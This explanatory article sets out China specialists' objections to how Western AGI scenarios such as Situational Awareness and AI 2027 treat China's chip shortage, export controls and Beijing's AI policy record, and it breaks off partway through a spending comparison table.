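# China specialists' objections to the compute gap in Western AGI scenarios

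## What AGI scenarios assume about China's chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Since 2024, several Western authors have published scenarios that describe, with dates, how AGI might arrive and how governments and companies would respond. Most of these scenarios treat China as the only serious rival to the United States, and most expect a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back. China specialists have objected to nearly every part of this account, including its assumptions about what China's leaders want and how much the chips matter.

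### Compute, chips and export controls

Compute is the processing power available to build and operate AI models. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A large training run uses many thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes compute, but it spreads more easily across many sites and depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Research takes compute too, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that a leading company in 2027 will spend about 35% of its compute on experiments and another 20% on generating training data. If that is roughly right, a developer short of chips will also be slower to find better methods.

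Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia sold widely in 2024. They divide a chip's peak rate of arithmetic by that of an H100. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, counts as roughly a third of an H100e. The unit works best for training and can mislead about inference. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which convert to only 224,000 H100e, yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it arguably beats the H100 at serving users. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a separate index for inference hardware that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

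Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose share of the relevant market Dean put at about 90%, manufactures them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits. These machines project patterns onto silicon with light of very short wavelength, and only ASML in the Netherlands has managed to build them. The processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which come mainly from SK Hynix in South Korea. Dean expected this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, rather than TSMC's production lines, to limit world output through 2027, because AI chips had taken up at most 3% of TSMC's leading lines in 2023. All these suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States. China's SMIC can make "7-nanometre" chips, the same generation as the A100, without EUV machines,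 but making much more advanced chips without them is hard.

The United States has tightened its controls on China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The most important rules here date from October 2022, when it restricted sales of chipmaking machines and of the A100 and similar chips, with limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept nearly all the arithmetic speed. A revision in October 2023 restricted those as well, and Nvidia turned to the much weaker H20, which it sold until April 2025. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign units of companies headquartered in China, a requirement that the Commerce Department restated in May 2026, according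 to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines that deal. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted case-by-case review of applications, as described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Six weeks later an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

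### The documents in dispute

Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released the book-length *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027 and that whoever then reached superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

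*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years month by month through two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI that can do AI research sets off an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while China steals the leading American model and stays close behind.

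Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) sketches two outcomes, an American lead of 12 to 24 months or near-parity. Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with the Chinese companies the paper describes, thinks the outcome depends on whether Washington stops Chinese developers from obtaining American chips and from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

### The chain of assumptions

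Put together, these works suggest an argument with five links:

1. Beijing wants AGI, and wants it soon.
2. Chips largely decide who leads.
3. China cannot make enough chips of its own in time.
4. The Chinese state can concentrate the chips it has.
5. A lead of months, or at most a few years, is decisive.

None of the three documents holds the whole chain in this form, and an objection that damages one of them may leave another untouched.

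Aschenbrenner expected China to join the race to AGI, but did not claim that it was already racing when he wrote. His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes what follows "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He allows that the government might prove incompetent or overregulate AI, though he would not count on either. Kokotajlo and colleagues date Beijing's shift to AGI to mid-2026. Until then, their fictional General Secretary prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. Evidence that Beijing had other priorities in 2024 or 2025 therefore refutes neither forecast. A critic has to show that the shift did not happen, or that it would not happen even as AI grew more powerful. Anthropic makes a looser claim, that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and it gives weight to Beijing's programme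 for spreading AI through the economy as well as to the most capable models.

The documents disagree more sharply about chips. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered its critics that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". Anthropic agrees, and holds that talent, data and better algorithms count for nothing if the compute is insufficient. Aschenbrenner disagreed. He expected electric power and the capacity to build quickly to limit the largest training clusters, and he thought China had the advantage there because in a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also credited algorithms with at least half of AI progress. The American lead he worried about was in ideas, which he thought China could easily steal.

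He also doubted that China would run short. "7nm is enough!", he wrote. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a Chinese-designed AI chip, gave a third to half the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and thought a determined state could pay the difference. He did not say how many such chips China could produce. The AI Futures Project expected significant Chinese production only in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if Washington robustly enforced its controls on equipment and components. Anthropic also judges that China's chipmakers will fall short in quantity and quality without better tools.

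In *AI 2027*, the Chinese state gathers researchers and chips around DeepCent and builds a giant data centre beside a nuclear power plant. This pooling keeps the race close despite the chip shortage. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes such pooling. In them, Chinese companies stay near the frontier separately, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Aschenbrenner also expected a national mobilisation, but one that would build new clusters. He did not describe the state pooling chips that companies already owned.

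How much a short lead matters depends on how fast AI improves late in the scenario. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years to the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and thought that months might be enough if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The AI Futures Project also placed the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic wants the 12-to-24-month lead and calls it enormously advantageous, but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It describes an ongoing contest in which faster adoption could outweigh weaker models.

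The compute gap also depends on when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project concedes that if the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s, China "will be in a strong position", because by then it may have its own advanced chips and will still have more power. A reader who rejects the short timetable therefore also has reason to doubt the compute gap.

### Three measures of the gap

The compute gap between the two countries can mean a difference in total compute, in the compute of the largest single developer, or in the chips that each side produces in a year. These come out very differently. Suppose that country A has five times the compute of country B and many competing companies, the largest of which controls 24% of the national total. Country B's government gathers 70% of its smaller stock into one project. B buys most of its chips abroad and makes few itself. In H100-equivalents:

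| Measure | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Largest single developer | 240,000 | 140,000 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Yearly production | 600,000 | 30,000 | 20 to 1 |

If B left its chips scattered and its largest company held only 40,000, the middle ratio would be 6 to 1, which is worse for B than the national ratio. B gains only if it pools its chips. *AI 2027* relies on this pooling, because early in 2027 OpenBrain has just twice DeepCent's compute, although the national gap is far wider.

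*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems and gives the United States about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%, the fivefold gap that scenario authors often cite. ChinaTalk instead counted chips by source and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, against a world total of about 20 million. Roughly a million of China's are in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rent them. Excluding these lowers China's share from about 14% to about 9%, so a national total depends on whether it counts only the chips inside a country or all those its companies can use.

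Figures for single developers need similar caution, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business and part of the rest to things like recommendation systems. OpenAI, which mostly rents, had about 1.7 million H100e, or 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation. ChinaTalk's figure for the whole of China is only about 1.6 times as large. A single Chinese project could have had about as much compute as OpenAI if Beijing had been able to devote most of the country's total to it, but no single Chinese company was likely to have that much.

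China looks weakest when measured by yearly chip production. One analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output for 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in processing power. That compares two companies and leaves out everything that Chinese developers import, smuggle or rent, so it is more useful for judging how the totals will change than for measuring what those developers can use today. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. A country cut off from new chips would quickly lose share of the total, even if it kept all the chips it already had.

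### Who the critics are

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, disputes seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper. Two of them are that the contest will be settled within a short window and that armies and economies will absorb new capabilities almost at once. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, questions the idea of a single decisive race in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, along with the accompanying policy of denying China as many chips as possible. A commentary in The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), objects mainly to the premise that China is racing to AGI.

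Kannegieter, who is not a China specialist, disputed Aschenbrenner's timetable on technical grounds. His argument that language models cannot reason is much less convincing now than when he made it. He also argued that even a ten-year delay would change which policies make sense, a point that does not depend on his view of the technology.

China specialists also disagree with one another, sometimes over the same evidence. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats him as an exception among Chinese developers, who in its view compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), which publishes research on Chinese policy, takes his words as one sign that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as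 attainable and necessary. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic.

Some people who follow China closely support the compute argument. ChinaTalk made its count because it considers the figure vital to judging export controls, and it wants Washington to require cloud companies to identify their customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of catching up with Nvidia's output. It calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

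## "Situational Awareness" and the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner judged China's chips mainly by cost. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he priced Huawei's Ascend 910B at about 120,000 yuan, or $17,000, and rated its performance close to that of Nvidia's A100. An H100 did roughly three times as much work and sold for $20,000 to $25,000, so a buyer needed about $51,000 worth of Huawei cards to match one. He therefore estimated that Chinese chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance.

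He thought the penalty would matter less for a whole data centre. Making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, cost less than a fifth of the selling price, and chips were only 50% to 60% of a data centre's cost. On those figures, an H100 that sells for $25,000 costs at most $5,000 to make. A Chinese factory that spent three times as much would still produce an equivalent for $15,000. At ten times the cost, the chip would come to $50,000, and the data centre would cost perhaps 50% to 60% more than an American one.

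This calculation is weak because it deals with price, while China's problem may be quantity. Extra money does not quickly produce EUV machines, better factory yields or high-bandwidth memory. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this gap, calling China's possible output "a critical open question" and noting that Huawei still relied on Western memory, which Washington had not yet restricted. He guessed that China could import its other chips and use all its 7-nanometre production lines for AI, with a reasonable chance of large-scale production in a few years. If the estimate Anthropic cites is right and Huawei's 2026 output is about 4% of Nvidia's, he was too optimistic about China's production.

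### A lead that China could steal

In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner argued that electricity would run short before chips did. Extrapolating from past growth, he projected that the largest training cluster would need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, the last being more than a fifth of current US electricity production. One year of TSMC's output could in principle supply enough chips for even the 2030 cluster. He gave China the advantage in building power plants but did not think the United States was bound to lose. Some 1,200 new gas wells and about $100 billion of power plants would supply 100 gigawatts. The barriers were permitting rules and climate commitments, which he called "entirely self-made".

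He worried more about theft. *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, distinguishes two things China could steal. One is a finished model's weights, which would matter most just before AI began to automate AI research. The other is what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more out of the same chips. He thought American companies were already leaking these secrets, and he predicted that key breakthroughs for AGI would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026.

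Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls roughly tripled what Chinese developers paid for compute, while American labs' algorithmic secrets could be worth a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. At the low figure, an American company would get thirty times as much from each dollar as a Chinese one, but only three times as much if the secrets were stolen. Some people had told him that stolen methods are useless without the unwritten know-how of the people who developed them. He answered that Chinese engineers already knew how to run large training jobs, and that the remaining ideas could be explained in a one-hour call.

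Aschenbrenner considered the American lead real but fragile, and unlike *AI 2027*, he did not count on chips to protect it. He overestimated China if its chip production stays small, whereas *AI 2027* underestimated China if production grows quickly.

He recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort but said, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP."

### The Commission's recommendation

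Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, went further. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the US government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in its purchasing system. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

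One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the public report gives no evidence for this. A freelance journalist who went through all 793 pages and 344 endnotes on the day of publication found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme. The Commission's summary of Chinese strategy describes heavy subsidies for high-tech manufacturing, listing AI alongside chips, batteries and robotics, aimed at self-sufficiency and dominance in key sectors. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as calling the two countries "neck and neck" in technology, with the leader varying from one technology to the next. That comparison covers the countries' capabilities and doesn't establish what Beijing is trying to build.

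The journalist, who is not a China specialist, also objected that nobody could tell when the programme had succeeded, because the Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people that would also surpass the smartest people at every task. Other complaints were that the Commission referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI, a company, as a model. These mistakes suggest that no technical reader checked the draft, but they have no bearing on China's intentions. The journalist compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and the Soviet Union turned out to have four. The journalist also argued that if a commission with these resources found no evidence of a Chinese race, that was a sign there was none. This is less convincing, because the commissioners also received classified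 briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex.

Similar claims predate the Commission's report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

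### Whether race talk can start a race

In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the AGI race story, and that many of its promoters profit from it. He also wrote the commentary in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI. He has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it may be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the world, Beijing might drop its other plans and start its own programme for fear of coming second, and Washington might then take that programme as proof that it was right.

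Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China is not yet committed to racing and urge the United States not to provoke it. Two of them had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no such race was under way. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, grants that the United States would probably win a race it had started, because it would be the only one racing, but asks what it would do next while China caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer is that, once American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence.

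The argument works only if Beijing responds to what Americans say, not just to what American AI can do. Aschenbrenner expected automated software engineering, soaring revenue and enormous data centres to alert the Party to AGI. Chinese leaders can see these for themselves, whatever anyone in Washington says. As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes, people who favour racing usually claim that China would race anyway. If they are right, milder language would at best delay the Chinese effort. A delay might still be valuable, since Aschenbrenner himself thinks months could matter.

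So far there is little sign that American talk of a race has changed Beijing's course, though governments can be slow and secretive. The Commission made its recommendation in November 2024, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Yet China's AI+ initiative does not mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore" ways to develop general AI. Beijing had also not begun to centralise compute when Rendall and colleagues published in October 2026.

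The most direct evidence of harm is a single remark. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is typical, American rhetoric weakens the people who might restrain a Chinese programme, but this is a smaller effect than causing China to start one.

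Better evidence that one government's stated ambitions can alarm another comes from the American side. Transformer dates American fear of an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese models posed no threat then, but the plan alone made American technology and defence circles take notice. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government that cannot measure its rival's strength has more reason to take the rival's stated aims seriously.

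American talk of an AGI race has probably affected China most through the policies it helped to justify. Transformer links the chip controls of October 2022 partly to officials' worries about AGI, and Graylin argues that controls have sped up China's efforts to develop its own chips. But Beijing would have had the same reason to want its own chips if Washington had imposed the controls for purely military purposes.

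The critics' claims are also in some tension with each other. The more firmly China's leaders believe that AI is an ordinary industrial technology, the less American talk of superintelligence should frighten them. If a few speeches could change their minds, Aschenbrenner was right to expect them to wake up to superintelligence. Talk of a race could matter most if Beijing is still undecided.

### Graylin's stag hunt

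Graylin's case against a single decisive race draws on 35 years of helping American companies build technology operations in China. He notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in 2026, down from 12 to 14, although Washington was tightening its controls for much of that time. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so the trend does not prove that they failed.

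Graylin's point about armies is harder to answer. Certifying a model for classified American military use can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months is of little use to an army that takes a year to adopt a new model. Aschenbrenner would reply that the first superintelligent systems might not need wide adoption, because they could disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

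Graylin objects that Washington treats the rivalry as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself, while China collects hares by putting practical AI into factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to concentrate on practical AI for now and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to manage the danger.

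In a stag hunt nobody can catch the stag alone, but Aschenbrenner and the Commission believe that the United States could gain a decisive lead by itself. Whether it could is the main question in dispute, so the comparison helps only readers who already doubt that such a lead is possible. Graylin also calls tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the optimal strategy when a game repeats. It is not optimal against every opponent, and cooperation lasts only while both sides expect more rounds, which a decisive lead would end.

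Graylin would keep narrow controls aimed at military and mass-casualty threats. He concedes that controls could buy time in a war and that officials may know things the public does not. He also accepts that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

### Preparing without knowing

The hawks reply that preparing for a Chinese race does not require proof of one. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had moved ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with its R1 model in January 2025. This supports Kuiken's point about capability, but it is weaker evidence of a state-led race, because Graylin reports that DeepSeek surprised the Chinese government too.

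Uncertainty is a good reason to prepare, but how far to go depends on how Beijing would react. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China mounts a serious AGI effort, and that being caught unprepared would do the United States 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 20 units. A crash programme might halve that harm to 50 but alarm Beijing enough to raise the chance to 50%. The expected harm would then be 25, before counting the cost of the programme. If the chance started at 60% and the programme raised it only to 70%, the expected harm would be 60 from waiting and 35 with the programme.

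Better security at AI companies makes sense on either set of numbers because it gives Beijing little cause for alarm. A public programme "dedicated to racing" is much riskier. Under Kuiken's rule, a lack of intelligence about a Chinese race is never reassuring, so nothing could show that the programme was unnecessary.

### Aschenbrenner's China predictions after two years

*How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March forum post by Jamie Harris, graded the whole of *Situational Awareness*, using Anthropic's model Claude for most of the analysis. It judged most of the predictions about China correct, but found that Aschenbrenner had failed to foresee independent Chinese innovation and the success of open models, which anyone can download and run. A second post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), followed in mid-year. It also relied heavily on Claude and built on Harris's work, so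 the two posts are not independent checks.

| Prediction of June 2024 | Due | Forum grade | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China makes 7-nanometre AI chips on a large scale | "A few years" | Right (March 2026) | Right about the technology, too optimistic about quantity so far |
| China outbuilds the United States on the largest clusters | About 2030 | Right about power (March 2026) | Right about power, no sign yet of larger clusters |
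| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | Right about espionage (March 2026) | Unproven |
| The Party wakes up to AGI | No date | Right (March 2026) | Disputed |
| Secret American methods create a lasting lead | "A few years" | Wrong (mid-2026) | Probably wrong, but he attached a condition |

Readers of Harris's post challenged several of these grades. One wrote that China had still not made a capable chip and was perhaps five years from doing so. This assessment is too harsh if the standard is the A100, which Aschenbrenner considered good enough, but fair if the standard is Nvidia's current chips.

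Fortune reported in August 2025 that powering data centres was a solved problem in China, while American growth increasingly depended on an overstretched grid. But the Carnegie Endowment found that the United States still had most of the world's advanced clusters in May 2025, and that its projects moved faster than those in most other countries. Carnegie also called the lead fragile because of grid capacity, permits and local opposition. China has spare electricity but does not yet have the biggest clusters, perhaps because it lacks the chips to fill them.

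The espionage grade rests on weak evidence. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI chip secrets. But he took them in 2022 and 2023, and Aschenbrenner had already cited his arrest when he made the forecast. One commenter saw no sign that the Chinese state had hacked a laboratory for weights or methods. Another replied that outsiders might not know by now if it had. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American AI companies remained vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

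Commenters also doubted that the Party saw AGI as urgent. One argued that Chinese spending on AI was tiny compared with American spending, and that Beijing was delaying imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Huawei, treating AI like an ordinary industry. A government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably take every chip it could get.

The dispute over open models is about how large a gap counts as a lead. The two-year scorecard put DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best closed models, and its author would reconsider the grade if the gap passed about 18 months for two generations in a row. A commenter replied that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting that closed models would keep their advantage. Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead only if they kept their secrets. A gap of a few months could mean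 that Chinese engineers found good methods themselves or that they obtained American ones, and Toner told the senators that both were happening.

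## Is Beijing trying to build AGI? The policy record

China's leaders rarely discuss AI in interviews, so outsiders judge their aims mostly from official plans and speeches. Lower officials treat these texts as instructions. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets a direction, and ministries, provinces and cities turn it into programmes with budgets. Party newspapers often explain afterwards what a new phrase means. A single mention of AGI in a national plan is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is trying to build it, though the evidence is stronger if money, chips or researchers follow.

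### The translation problem

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "for general use" and the last four mean "artificial intelligence", so both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI" are correct translations. But a chatbot that drafts letters and summarises contracts is already general-purpose AI, while AGI would have to match people at nearly all cognitive work. Officials also write about 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, as opposed to models made for one industry. English readers who see "general" in a translated policy document cannot tell which of these the drafters meant.

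The term 通用人工智能 goes back at least to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes the line, which lists "mathematical models and theory" for 通用人工智能 as a research subject. Qian accepts in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (ChinaTalk, March 2026) that in 2017 one could safely read the term as general-purpose AI.

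The 2017 plan had three stages, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*: keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets of 150 billion yuan for the first stage and 400 billion for the second were for the industry's output and did not commit the state to any spending. According to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, one of the plan's principles was to use the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects, which is what AGI scenario writers expect China to do. But in the debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, the Skeptic points out that the resulting "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

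### The Politburo's phrase and the ministry's 1,024 chips

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk describes this as the first time China's top leaders had used the term. A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, which it described as systems that can handle many tasks and are still at an early stage. This favours the modest translation, though a writer could describe the first steps towards AGI in the same way.

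The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's use of the phrase is better evidence of Beijing's intentions. The ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for AI, by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000, about a hundred times as large. Given how small its target was, the ministry is unlikely to have thought that the Politburo had ordered a race to AGI.

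### The AI+ plan of August 2025

The State Council set out the full plan for the AI+ initiative in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. English accounts often overstate these targets. For example, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. The Chinese text refers to the spread of "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, which might include a new phone with an AI assistant. It does not define the population in which officials will measure adoption.

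The State Council gave no spending figure in the plan. It called for more bank lending, public funds, long-term investment and government purchasing, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. Two passages could bear on AGI. One supports research into several technical routes and new model architectures, and the other covers faster engineering work on "ultra-large" AI computing clusters, with no size, site or date. The term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) does not appear in the plan.

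American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a National AI Industry Investment Fund that began with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to contribute their own money. By then, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba had promised to spend more than six times the fund's initial amount on its own cloud and AI hardware over three years.

### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

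The term 通用人工智能 appears again in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. The drafters encouraged work on AI that combines text with images and sound, agents, robots, and groups of cooperating AI systems, then added that China should "explore" development paths for 通用人工智能. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* observes that this addition takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages, and infers that the drafters did not understand what they were writing about.

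Specialists disagree about how to translate the term. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan renders it as "general-purpose" AI. She also notes that the term does not appear in the Government Work Report, which sets tasks for a single year, and concludes that officials see the subject as worthwhile in the long term but not urgent. Qian reads the term as AGI because the plan treats general-purpose large models separately.

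The Chinese wording supports Qian's reading. The drafters used 通用人工智能 in one sentence and 通用大模型 in the next, so they had a separate term for ordinary general-purpose models. By 2026 China also had plenty of general-purpose AI in the modest sense, and a government has little reason to explore paths to technology its citizens already use. AGI is therefore the more likely meaning here, though it was not in 2017 and probably was not in 2023.

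Exploring AGI is still far from racing to build it. The plan's chapter on computing power applies the verb 论证 to ultra-large clusters, a term officials use for assessing a project before they decide on it. Seven months earlier the State Council had wanted faster engineering work on such clusters, so the wording shows no growing urgency. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another DigiChina contributor, expects much of the money to come through banks. Some banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies, and loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That is a lot of credit, but it is for technology in general.

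AI as a whole has clearly risen in importance. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of it in the new plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor. He also found much military language, including talk of storming fortified positions and winning the "strategic initiative", which shows a competitiveness that a search for the term AGI alone would miss.

### Xi's speech in July 2026

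Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 praised open-source AI and the AI+ initiative, but the Chinese text does not contain 通用人工智能, the term for artificial general intelligence (*习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, 2026). The only new commitments of people or resources were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for AI applications with six regional blocs, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

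But Xi did ask how people should get along with "thinking machines", and he called for timely measures against 失控, "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says that call was his first known reference to the risk in AI specifically. He had raised it with the Politburo in January, but for future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place.

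Leaders who worry about losing control of AI presumably expect it to become powerful, which makes it harder to claim that they see it as just another industrial tool. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and independence from foreign technology, and Arcesati is not sure that Xi shares the concerns of Western safety researchers. VandeHei reports that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's intelligence service, warned publicly that AI threatened "political security" and could be used in "cognitive warfare against China". A Party that fears this might want powerful AI for itself, or might prefer that nobody in China build it.

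### The case that China is not racing

ChinaTalk's Believer and Skeptic spend much of their debate on money. The Believer cites the largest Chinese announcements of early 2025, and the Skeptic sets American figures beside them:

| Chinese spending | Amount | American comparison | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China's AI programme, yearly | $28 billion | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, intended yearly | $100 billion | 3.6 to 1 |
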